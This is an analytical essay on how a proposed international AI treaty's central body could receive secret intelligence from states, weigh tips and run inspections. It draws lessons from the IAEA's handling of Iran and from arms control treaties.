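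Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the outcome is worth 10, the loss from adaptation is 6, and publishing the evidence would raise the chance of success by 0.4. Publishing would bring an expected gain of 0.4 × 10 = 4 but a certain loss of 6, so the state is better off staying silent.

Now suppose the state can take its secret to a confidential body. Other governments see only the body's conclusion, which persuades them a little less, so the chance of success rises by 0.3 and the expected gain is 3. If the risk of a leak is 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The expected net gain is 1.8, so the state shares.

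With these numbers, the state would share its evidence with the body even if the risk of a leak were almost 50 percent. The body's reputation matters as much as its ability to keep secrets. If members thought it biased and its word raised the chance of success by only 0.1, the expected gain would be 1, less than the expected cost of 1.2, and the state would stay silent even though the body kept secrets as well as before.

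The best choice also depends on how valuable the source is:

| Adaptation cost | Net gain from publishing | Net gain from telling the body | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8 | Publish |
| 6 | −2 | 1.8 | Tell the body |
| 12 | −8 | 0.6 | Tell the body |
| 20 | −16 | −1 | Stay silent |

A confidential body would therefore receive mostly moderately sensitive secrets. States would publish the least sensitive ones themselves and withhold the most valuable, such as anything from an informant close to the head of a rival's AI programme. This would still be better than states sharing only the least sensitive secrets.

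### The test on the nuclear agency

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the theory on the IAEA. They combined new data on the intelligence states had disclosed to the agency with an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it with the agency and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities than before. Carnegie and Carson conclude that the better protection caused both changes.

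The direction of the result fits the theory, but the timing makes the cause hard to establish. The agency's reforms followed the end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson say made the reforms politically possible. The end of the Cold War may also have made states more willing to share intelligence, regardless of how well the agency protected it. In addition, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, which gave the United States and others an urgent reason to help the agency find other secret programmes.

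The fall in suspected facilities has other possible explanations. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around this time, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors. Those decisions had a lot to do with changes of government and easing regional tensions, and probably little to do with how the IAEA stored its files.

More specifically, the theory predicts that once an organisation can protect the information, states will share more about their rivals but not much more about their friends. A general improvement in international relations would be less likely to produce that difference, so looking for it could help to separate these explanations. The test is imperfect, however, because the end of the Cold War also turned American attention towards hostile regional powers such as Iraq and North Korea.

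Another problem is that researchers can count only the secret disclosures that have come to light. If officials became more willing to talk about intelligence sharing after the Cold War, that could explain some of the apparent increase.

Carnegie and Carson also interviewed people who work with such organisations, and broadly found that sensitive information rarely leaks from them. This is useful evidence about leaks by careless staff and angry officials, but weaker evidence about theft by a competent intelligence service, because the organisation may never notice it.

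### Inside a receiving office

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes its Information Consolidation division responsible for receiving secrets. They want the division to be robust enough to convince intelligence services that sharing poses minimal risk to their methods, but the draft leaves most of the procedure unspecified. Carnegie and Carson's account of existing organisations can fill many of the gaps.

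Suppose an electrician tells a member's intelligence service that he has wired a building for about 3,000 H100 chips. The building is not on its country's register, which under the draft must include any cluster of more than 16. The member decides to tell the division.

The safest way for a member to submit intelligence is to have an officer brief two or three senior officials in person and leave few papers behind. A secure electronic channel suits material that arrives regularly, such as satellite images, but it creates copies and gives hackers something to attack. When submitting intelligence, the member also sets its terms, including who may see the report and whether the division may use it in public.

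**Removal of source details.** The officials who hear the briefing split it into two files. One describes the electrician and how he knows what he knows. The other, the working file, has the address, the approximate number of chips and a grade for how reliable he seems. The facts themselves can identify him even without his name. If he reports 3,024 chips and only four people know the exact figure, the working file should give "about 3,000". If only one team of electricians ever entered the building, even the rounded figure may expose him. Unlike with public scrubbing, the full details still exist inside the division, so somebody other than the accuser can check the vaguer version against them.

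**Restricted storage.** The division needs levels of secrecy, a list of who may see each level, a record of who opened what, and penalties for leaks. It could keep its most sensitive papers in a safe. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation had built a separate secure computer system for technical details. The risk of a leak rises with the number of readers. If each person with access had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a report, 22 readers would produce the 20 percent risk in the earlier example. With 69 readers the risk would reach 50 percent, and the member would do better to stay silent.

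**Analysis.** Specialists compare the working file with the country's declarations, customs records, electricity data and other members' reports. They need the skill to disagree with a powerful member's intelligence service and the independence to reject its evidence when it is wrong. A record of rejecting faulty reports would help the division's reputation more than any promise of neutrality, but disputes over whether evidence is genuine can continue whatever procedures the division follows. If the division keeps staff who are citizens of the accused state away from the file, that state will call the analysis biased, but if it gives them access, the member with the source may withhold its next report.

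**Release.** The division tells members its conclusion without the electrician's evidence. It could write a full version for a few staff and a redacted one for everyone else. A better method, where it works, is to use the tip to find evidence that anyone can see. For example, the division might buy a commercial satellite image of the building, notice cooling equipment that an ordinary warehouse wouldn't need, and publish the image instead of the electrician's report. But the building's owners may wonder why anyone picked out an ordinary-looking warehouse, so the division should order images of fifty other buildings at the same time.

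Carnegie and Carson also consider it much less risky to give information to a small, specialised staff than to the sprawling UN bureaucracy. They cite the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's remark that most diplomats in New York assume the United States and others routinely intercept their communications. The UN's wide membership makes it attractive for setting AI rules, but its New York headquarters would be a poor place to keep shared intelligence secret.

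### Automatic access for the United States and China

The draft gives the United States and China privileged access, which would undo much of this. It requires the technical staff to give both governments everything the staff receive or generate, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues reason that neither power will trust an agreement unless it can check compliance through its own analysis. That is sensible for declarations and inspection results, but sharing secret tips this way is a serious mistake.

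If the electrician's building were in China, the division would have to pass his report to the Chinese government. The risk that the target sees the evidence would be 100 percent, so the member in the earlier example would weigh an expected gain of 3 against a certain loss of 6 and stay silent. A Chinese service with an informant in an American laboratory would be in the same position. The division would therefore receive evidence mainly about smaller countries, although the agreement depends most on what the United States and China are doing. Even when reporting on smaller countries, members would be showing samples of their methods to two of the world's most capable intelligence powers.

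The draft could keep automatic access for routine information and let members restrict the secrets they submit. But the United States and China would have to accept that an office they pay for might hold evidence against them that they could not read. They might refuse, particularly if they suspected the office of acting on false reports. As a compromise, the office could tell the accused government the allegation after a fixed period, but never the details of the source.

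### Originator control

Intelligence services that share with each other usually insist on originator control, also called the third-party rule, under which nobody may pass on shared intelligence without the consent of the service that supplied it. Scher and colleagues mention the rule as a practice that their technical body could adapt, and note that the rule may even keep information from the people who oversee the services. The rule seems hard to reconcile with automatic access for two governments.

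The rule reassures the supplier but limits how analysts can use the evidence. Without the supplier's consent, they can't show it to the accused state and ask for an explanation, quote it to members who doubt the conclusion, or give it to inspectors who need to know where to look. Any of these uses might help settle the case but might also expose the source.

Publishing a finding that draws on several services requires consent from each of them. If three services have each supplied an essential piece, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing to publication, the chance that all three agree is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Adding a fourth service with the same chance of agreeing would strengthen the analysis but reduce the chance of publishing it to about 41 percent.

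*Maintain Impediments*, a study of the Carter administration's response to Pakistan's enrichment programme, finds that the United States learned of the programme in stages and that French and British intelligence was crucial. France and Britain had their own sources to protect, so the United States would probably have needed their permission to publish everything it knew.

Analysts may also be unable to tell whether two reports come from the same source. Suppose that Canada and Japan each report the same secret data centre. To find out whether both got the information from the same American source, the division would have to tell each country something about the other's report, which originator control forbids. The division could at least ask every supplier to state whether a report is first-hand, without naming the source. A supplier might still not know where its own partner got the information.

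Members could make the rule less rigid by giving some consents in advance. When supplying a report, a service might allow its conclusion to be used in public, allow selected details to be shown to inspectors, or allow neither. Consent might widen automatically after a few years, when the source is out of danger. A power for the director to override a supplier in an emergency could avoid delays during which a dangerous training run might finish. But it would also lead each service to hold back its best evidence, because the service would count a possible override as part of the leak risk.

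### Agency documents in Iran's hands

The IAEA has used intelligence from member states for decades, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Yet Iran appears to have obtained the agency's confidential papers at least once. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that agency documents had circulated among Iranian military, government and nuclear officials between 2004 and 2006. According to OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes*, a summary of the Journal's report, the officials could use the documents to prepare cover stories and falsify records before inspectors arrived. The evidence was among more than 10,000 documents that Israeli intelligence had seized from an archive in Tehran in 2018. Israel had an obvious interest in the story, though the Journal reviewed some of the documents.

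The agency later made a similar accusation, telling its members in a confidential report of 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* (2025) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as dating the episode to "a few years ago", so it may or may not be the leak the Journal described. Iran called the accusation slanderous and complained that the agency had shown no proof. The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*.

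A list of questions is damaging even without source details. An official who reads "Who delivered equipment to the north building in March?" learns that the agency knows about the building and the delivery, and can agree an answer with his colleagues. The receiving office described above would have protected the electrician's name better than its own plans. It would need to guard working papers, interview questions and travel bookings as carefully as the secrets that members send.

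A leak to the violator also reduces the benefit of sharing, because the violator can hide the evidence before anyone inspects. Suppose the gain in the earlier example stays at 3 if nothing leaks but falls to 1.5 if the evidence leaks. With a leak risk of *r*, the expected gain is 3 − 1.5*r* and the expected loss is 6*r*. The two are equal when *r* is 3 / 7.5, or 40 percent, so the member shares only below that level, whereas previously it would have shared at any risk below 50 percent. At a risk of 20 percent it would still share, so occasional thefts need not end sharing.

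Carnegie and Carson make a similar argument from experience. One of their interviewees admitted that members of his organisation expected a few states known for hacking to get into some of its systems, but still used the systems because they kept out nearly everyone else. This is less reassuring for AI, because the states most able to break into a central body include the United States and China, whose projects would be the subject of many of its most important files. A system that kept out 180 governments but not those two could protect an informant in a small country while failing to protect one in Beijing or California.

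Members can also leak secrets. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes a document about Iran's nuclear work that officials from a country critical of Iran gave to the press. Tighter storage at the IAEA could not have prevented this leak if the officials had their own copy. A central body might reduce the damage by wording each member's copy slightly differently, so that a published extract would show whose copy had leaked.

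### The conflict with openness

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that keeping secrets this way conflicts with the idea that international organisations should work in the open. The idea goes back at least to President Woodrow Wilson, who called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" during the First World War, and it became much stronger after the Cold War. Many organisations have since opened their archives and published more of their deliberations, while some, including the IAEA and the World Bank, have strengthened their protection of sensitive information.

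The objection is partly about fairness. A government accused of hiding a data centre would want to see the evidence, and the other members would have to trust the analysts. If the analysts were corrupt or wrong, hardly anyone outside the office could find out. Secrecy also makes honest staff less likely to discover their own mistakes, because outsiders who might know a simple explanation for the building are never asked.

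An office can be more open about its methods than about its sources. It could publish its standards of evidence, the number of reports received and rejected each year, and old files once they could no longer hurt anyone. The IAEA seems to have done too little of this, though explaining how its analysts weigh a tip would not have exposed any informants. Hibbs found that specialists had spent a decade quietly changing how the agency checks on nuclear activities without properly explaining the changes even to its members, some of whom distrusted a system they saw as driven by other countries' intelligence.

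Openness about methods would not satisfy everyone, and pressure for more openness can weaken a confidentiality system. Carnegie and Carson found that this happened at the World Bank's centre for settling disputes between investors and governments, after leaks and a crisis over its legitimacy. If a central body for AI responded to similar pressure by publishing more of its evidence, members would probably share less with it.

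## From a tip to an inspection

A central body that receives a secret report has to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to send inspectors. Acton argues that national intelligence agencies and international inspectors have complementary strengths. The agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of secret cheating. The inspectors have more legitimacy, so they can visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. They often need an agency's tip to know where to go. Acton admits that passing on such tips is controversial, although arms control agreements generally permit it. He thinks it became more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran, which also led to a long argument about how far an international body should trust the intelligence it is given.

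### What a tip is worth

Take the electrician's report of 3,000 chips in an undeclared building. Suppose that about 2 percent of buildings like it hide a data centre, and that analysts would be ten times likelier to receive such a report if the charge were true than if it were false. (These numbers are invented.) The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that the charge is true divided by the chance that it is false. The report multiplies the odds by ten:

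2/98 × 10 = 20/98

Odds of 20 to 98 are a probability of 20/118, or 17 percent. So the building probably has an innocent use, even though the report was quite strong evidence. An official who hears "ten times as likely" and forgets the starting probability of 2 percent will badly overrate the report.

A second, independent item of equal strength, such as a customs record of a matching chip shipment, multiplies the odds by ten again, raising them to 200 to 98, a probability of 67 percent. But if the second item is the same electrician's story passed on by another government, the probability stays close to 17 percent, because that government would have sent the story whether or not the electrician was right.

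Analysts often can't tell which of these situations they are in, and even a small doubt about whether the reports are independent greatly weakens the second one. Suppose that a service would pick up a report like this in 50 percent of true cases and 5 percent of false ones, which gives the ratio of ten. If there is a 10 percent chance that the second service is only repeating the first one's source, the second report multiplies the odds by about 3.8 and raises the probability to 44 percent instead of 67. If the chance of repetition is 50 percent, the probability reaches only 23 percent.

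Forgery limits the value of evidence in a similar way, even when the evidence is a set of detailed engineering drawings that looks almost conclusive. Suppose genuine drawings would reach the analysts in 20 percent of true cases, and a hostile service would plant convincing fakes in 2 percent of false ones. The drawings then multiply the odds that the allegation is true by ten, however impressive they look. Forensic tests raise that figure if they make a fake harder to pass off.

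### The papers on Iran's nuclear work

In 2005 a member state told the IAEA about a collection of documents that became known as the "alleged studies". The IAEA (2011) described more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They appeared to show Iran working on a uranium compound called green salt, testing high explosives and redesigning the re-entry vehicle of a missile to carry a new payload.

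The agency did not name the state. In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, discusses one account of where the papers came from. In that account, a former German official told the journalist Gareth Porter that German intelligence had obtained them in 2004 from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an opposition group hostile to Iran's government. According to the memoirs of Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency at the time, other papers, on a device for starting a nuclear chain reaction, came from Israel. Butt cites the memoirs in *Progress in Iran Nuclear Talks Depends on the Israeli Government Coming Clean*, an openly partisan argument against the evidence.

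To check the alleged studies, the agency's staff met several times with the state that had supplied them and questioned it about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten states supplied other material, including information on finances, purchases and the travel of people said to be involved. The agency also used satellite images, carried out its own inspections and interviewed participants, including a leading figure in the secret network that had sold nuclear technology. In 2011 it judged the information to be "overall, credible".

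The agency called its sources independent, but outsiders could not check whether the ten states were repeating reports from one or two intelligence services. The agency's own interviews were probably more valuable because no other government had selected what its staff heard, although witnesses can also lie to inspectors.

Iran responded to the alleged studies in 2008 with a 117-page assessment that dismissed them as forged, though it confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations. That helps the agency's case only slightly, because a competent forger would use real names. Jenkins adds that Iran never saw all the material and that nobody has satisfactorily explained some errors in it, but he accepts that there is no proof that anyone fabricated it.

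Butt cites Iraq as an example of a better way to handle suspect documents. In about 1995, inspectors showed some to Iraqi officials, who pointed out mistakes that the agency could confirm independently. An accused government knows its own letterheads, job titles and laboratories better than outside analysts. It also has strong reason to lie about them, so its objections are useful only if someone else can check them.

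In October 2014 Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative at the IAEA, demanded that the agency disclose the origin of any information that didn't come from its own inspections, and defend that information's credibility in open discussion before the board. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who had both worked at the agency, made a related complaint, which Jenkins quotes. They said a government could give its documents to an assistant in the director's office or brief officials in its own embassy, but no established process existed for showing the documents to the accused state or the board. They preferred the procedure for chemical weapons, in which the accuser presents its case to a council and the accused can answer.

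Meeting Berdennikov's demand would have revealed where each tip came from to the 35 governments on the board, some of which would have tried to find the informant. An AI body could disclose less and still meet part of the objection. It could tell its council how many separate original sources the evidence has, whether its own staff had spoken to any of them, and which parts of the evidence the staff had confirmed. With the same information about the Iran evidence, the board would have had more basis for judging it, though Iran's government might still have called it forged.

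### What inspectors found later

Iran and the IAEA agreed in July 2015 to settle the open questions by the end of the year. Inspectors visited several sites, and the agency's director went to the military complex at Parchin. The agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that, before the end of 2003, Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive, and that some work continued afterwards without coordination. Iran denied that there had been any such programme, but confirmed a significant part of what the agency knew about the organisations involved.

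Other suspicions weakened as the agency investigated. In 2011 inspectors had measured 19.8 kg less uranium material at one laboratory than Iran had declared, but the agency concluded in 2014 that the uranium involved was within the normal uncertainty of its measurements. It found no undeclared system for producing nuclear fuel beyond what Iran had belatedly admitted. The process for making uranium salts was technically flawed and worse than the one in Iran's declared programme. A critic could take the flaws as a sign of forgery, but a small group working in secret might also have designed a poor process.

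According to USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the assessment found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some skills, and found no credible signs of it after 2009. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015) reports that the board adopted a resolution on the assessment that December.

Israel reopened the argument when it took Iran's nuclear archive from Tehran in 2018. The IAEA (2018) at first restated its 2015 conclusions. FDD (2019), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, argued that the archive showed more advanced work than the agency had recognised. But Israel supplied the archive, so anyone who suspected Israel of forging the earlier papers would have doubted the archive too.

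Physical samples were harder to dismiss. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors sampled three sites that Iran had not declared and found uranium particles at all three. Iran attributed the particles at one site, near Marivan, to an old mine, and the agency accepted this as a possible explanation. But in May 2025 the agency concluded that several undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

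That makes the charge of wholesale forgery look weak. It supports the main claim with evidence that inspectors collected themselves, though it doesn't authenticate every page, since a forger can add false documents to a true story. About 15 years passed between the first papers and the last samples. An AI regime would have much less time, because a model trained in secret could be obsolete within two years.

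### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since.

Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the attack, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started, but they cancelled. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Since the war, inspectors have visited only the power plant at Bushehr. They have been unable to check 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which they should normally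 verify every month. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has estimated that this would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November. Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States and Israel struck the country again in February 2026. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster, reports that Iran's ambassador said blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect. Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency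 to keep what it knew confidential.

The dispute used to be about whether documents were genuine, and is now about whether inspectors can get access. A government that read this history before joining an AI regime might conclude that admitting inspectors does not prevent an attack and may help the attacker choose targets. The draft by Scher and colleagues would not reassure it much, because Article XII lets members use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, to stop the development of superintelligence, and asks the other members not to retaliate.

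### The timetable in the draft agreement

Under Article XI of the same draft, a member that suspects another first notifies it and asks for clarification, and informs the Executive Council and the head of the technical staff. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify the matter, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* says the drafters halved the period because digital developments spread so quickly, and that they think even five days may be too long.

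If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for help. The council can have its technical staff collect more documents or hold closed sessions with experts, and the accuser can request a challenge inspection. Once the council approves the inspection, the accused government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors may give the council only information relevant to the agreement.

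Five days can be too long to wait for a government's answer. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, but the 3,000 chips in the electrician's building would need only about four days at their full theoretical speed, so a government could finish a banned training run before its answer was due. Real training runs usually reach no more than half that speed, so eight or ten days is more realistic. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's own decision, which could easily take longer than the other steps combined.

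A member with good evidence can request an inspection under Article X without asking for clarification first. That avoids warning the suspect, but it means accusing a government that might have an innocent explanation. Asking first seems sensible for a report at 17 percent, but probably not for one at 67 percent when a large cluster is already running.

The 24 hours of notice work better for detecting chips than software. It would be very difficult to remove 3,000 chips from a hall in a day while foreign officials searched the lorries. Copying a trained model out over a network and erasing the logs would be much easier. Inspectors could therefore usually establish that an undeclared cluster existed, which would itself be a violation, but they might never learn what it had been used for.

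The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The limit protects members from harassment and gives the central body a reason to wait for better evidence. If each inspected site had a 17 percent chance of a violation, inspectors who missed nothing would find three or four violations on average in 20 inspections. At 67 percent, they would find about 13. But the limit is the same for every country, whether it has most of the world's AI chips or hardly any.

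### Who can block an inspection

The two versions of the draft differ most on who approves an inspection. In the September 2025 text, published on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a majority of the Executive Council is enough, which means eight of its 15 members. The November text requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Older treaties are stricter with the accused:

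| Agreement | Rule for approving an inspection | Can the accused block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 council members object within 12 hours | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Needs 30 of 51 council votes | No |
| Draft of September 2025 | Needs a majority of the council | No |
| Draft of November 2025 | Needs consensus of the council | Yes, if it sits on the council |

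Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead by default, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes on it. The November draft reverses that default. It would also let a council member veto the inspection of a friendly state. If a Gulf state hosted a secret American cluster, the United States could veto a visit there as easily as one to Texas.

The veto matters less at declared data centres, where inspectors would always be present and both powers would see everything the technical staff learn. Challenge inspections are mostly for undeclared sites, where the two powers would have only their spies and satellites. The two powers might well refuse to join without the veto, which is the best argument for it, but smaller members would be accepting inspections that the two strongest could avoid.

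Other states could still learn something from a veto. Suppose a guilty government would block an inspection 90 percent of the time, and an innocent one, worried about its other secrets, would do so 45 percent of the time. A veto would then double the odds of guilt, raising its probability from 67 percent to 80 percent. This is still far from proof. Analysts mistakenly took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of guilt.

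Majority voting also has weaknesses, since eight governments could approve an inspection for political reasons, or an accused power could pressure eight into refusing. Both versions also require the accused and the accuser to approve each inspector, so a state that had lost the vote could still reject one inspector after another. The draft tries to prevent this by having the technical staff keep lists of approved inspectors ready. This would work only if a state could not remove people from the lists after an accusation.

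### Evidence from 33 treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a dataset of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how they used the dataset at a two-day workshop in April 2026 to ask what inspections an AI treaty would need.

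They found that the number of parties to a treaty is closely associated with who inspects. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other about 95 percent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many parties use an international organisation's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for two-party treaties. Hundreds of states could hardly organise visits to one another, and an accused government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as political. The November draft is unusual by this standard because it combines nearly universal membership with inspections that depend on two rivals.

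All ten promises in the dataset not to interfere with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, appear in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that a multilateral AI treaty with a non-interference promise would be new. That may be slightly overstated, because Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the nuclear test ban treaty, which has many parties.

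International organisations also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA has cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and the test ban organisation has a network of 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want an AI treaty to rely first on continuous monitoring of computing, with inspections as a backstop. However, these figures count what negotiators chose and don't measure whether it worked, so they are better evidence that an arrangement is acceptable than that it detects cheating.

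Inspecting AI differs in some ways from inspecting older weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so a chemical inspector only has to determine whether it is present. Someone inspecting a cluster of AI chips may have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous, which takes rare skills. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

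### Why states don't ask for challenge inspections

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although its voting rule makes such an inspection very hard to block. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to politics, arguing that states don't request an inspection when a great power protects the violator. Syria fits this explanation well. Many governments believed that it had kept chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, but Russia protected it and no state requested an inspection.

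A patron can't be the whole explanation, since many suspected states have had none. The accuser also takes a considerable risk. Suppose it is 67 percent sure of a violation, and inspectors would miss one violation in five because the evidence had been moved. They then have only a 54 percent chance of finding one. If they find nothing, the probability of a violation falls to 29 percent, still well above the original 2 percent, but the accused government will announce that it has been cleared. The accuser may have exposed a source to get the inspection, and can expect a request to inspect its own territory in return.

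States also have gentler options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the chemical weapons organisation to come to Britain and identify the poison. It did not request an inspection in Russia, where a few days' notice would have been enough time to clean a laboratory. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but probably not much, because no state has used it in almost thirty years.

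Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers to avoid this problem. An unusual pattern in a data centre's computing would start an inspection without any government having to accuse another. This would help with violators that have powerful allies, so long as the council could not veto the trigger.

False alarms would be the main difficulty. If 20 of 1,000 declared data centres were breaking the rules, a trigger that caught 90 percent of violators but also went off at 9 percent of innocent sites would produce 18 correct alarms and about 88 false ones. Each alarm would have a 17 percent chance of being right, the same as the electrician's tip, and inspecting every flagged site could quickly use up a country's annual limit. It would be better for an alarm to start an automatic request for clarification, with an inspection only if the answer failed to explain the pattern. The triggers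 would also work only where meters were already installed. An undeclared building would have none, so finding it would still depend on a government being willing to pass on a tip.

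## Members with unequal intelligence capabilities

Most members of a near-universal regime would never have a secret tip to pass on. Only a few countries, including the United States and China, have reconnaissance satellites, spies in many countries and the means to intercept messages worldwide. These two also hold more than 80 percent of recent AI computing power. Most countries have little capacity for either intelligence gathering or AI development, but some are strong in one of them. Russia has large intelligence services but little frontier AI, while the United Arab Emirates has huge data centres but much less ability to monitor those of other countries.

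The regime would therefore depend heavily on the United States and China to watch each other. Each would often want to expose the other's violations. But if both broke a limit on training and each knew of the other's violation, both might keep quiet to avoid being exposed, and few other members could find out.

### Choosing what to share, and when

A well-informed state can mislead a central body by choosing which true findings to report. In an invented example, 100 clusters of AI chips are hidden, 50 in countries friendly to a powerful state and 50 in countries hostile to it. The state finds 30 in each group, but reports 27 of those in hostile countries and only three of those in friendly ones. The central body may conclude that the state's opponents cheat nine times as often as its friends.

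A second power with equal skill and the opposite friendships would correct this imbalance. If the two powers find clusters independently, the body learns of about 28 on each side. If the second power finds only 20 percent of the clusters, the body learns of about 27 on one side and 11 on the other, which is still lopsided, but less so.

Two rival powers with equal intelligence capabilities would still treat some countries unfairly. When a country hid a cluster, the body would hear of it 57 percent of the time if one power protected the country and the other was hostile to it, 79 percent if neither protected it, and 12 percent if both did. A small state without a powerful friend would have good reason to complain about this difference, even if it was guilty.

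A state that holds intelligence also gains some power from choosing when to report it. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near the city of Qom. American officials said they had known about it for several years. They went public after learning that Iran knew the plant had been discovered, and by then Iran had already told the IAEA about it. The United States had defensible reasons to wait, including the disclosure dilemma, but the agency's inspectors lost years in which they could have asked questions. A government with evidence of a secret AI data centre could similarly delay revealing it until an important vote, or privately offer to stay silent in exchange for a concession.

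A member with much better intelligence than the others could also reward friends with information and cut off states that displeased it. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, after a public quarrel between the two presidents, and resumed when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. If a country relied on one great power for warnings about dangerous AI projects, it would think carefully before voting against that power in the regime's council.

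### Privileged access in the draft agreement

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues makes this inequality part of the rules. The United States and China would automatically have access to everything the technical staff learn, and each would also run its own verification effort.

The United States and China would also collect much of the information. A training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could start only after on-site inspectors representing both countries had approved it in writing. The developer would first have to submit a report with all its training code and data. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in other countries and could place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research.

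Other members would learn much less. Their officials might hear which tests the technical staff had run on a model and receive a summary of the results. The head of the technical staff could share more if that seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The council could also give sensitive information to governments it invited to its discussions.

If the French company Mistral wanted to train a medium-sized model, it would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official, whose countries are home to its strongest competitors. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but an engineer among them could remember a useful idea. American and Chinese companies would need the same two signatures, and France would have no say over those companies.

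Scher and colleagues give two practical reasons for this: the two powers need to check compliance for themselves, and two separate efforts would provide a useful backup for the technical staff. They do not rule out a larger council, and leave its membership to negotiation.

These are good reasons to give the two powers a lot of information, but weaker reasons to give everyone else so little. The best argument for limiting what other members receive is security. A full register of the world's AI data centres would be useful to a saboteur, and it would be harder to protect in 190 capitals than in two. But the technical staff could safely send every member each country's total number of chips and a list of inspections with their results.

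An excluded government would have little chance of improving its position from inside the agreement. It could recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and the council's own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. All parties would be invited to a review conference every three years. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, and then disable its large chip clusters or move them to a place the council approved. It could still face sabotage or military action afterwards if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

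The draft also lets verification rules differ between clusters, partly so that armies and intelligence agencies can face less intrusive monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that this could damage the agreement if members saw it as unfair. The countries with the most military computing would benefit most from the exception, and they are probably also the ones that would receive everyone else's data.

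The draft is more unequal in its treatment of information than the non-proliferation treaty, which it often cites as a precedent. That treaty is also unequal, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, but its inspectors work for the IAEA, which does not give its confidential inspection files to any government.

### The nuclear test ban's monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes a very different approach, in which members share a common monitoring system. The plan provides for 321 stations in 89 countries, most of them now working, and 16 laboratories:

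- 170 seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground.
- 80 radionuclide stations look for radioactive particles, and about half of them also look for radioactive gases.
- 60 infrasound stations listen for very low sounds in the air.
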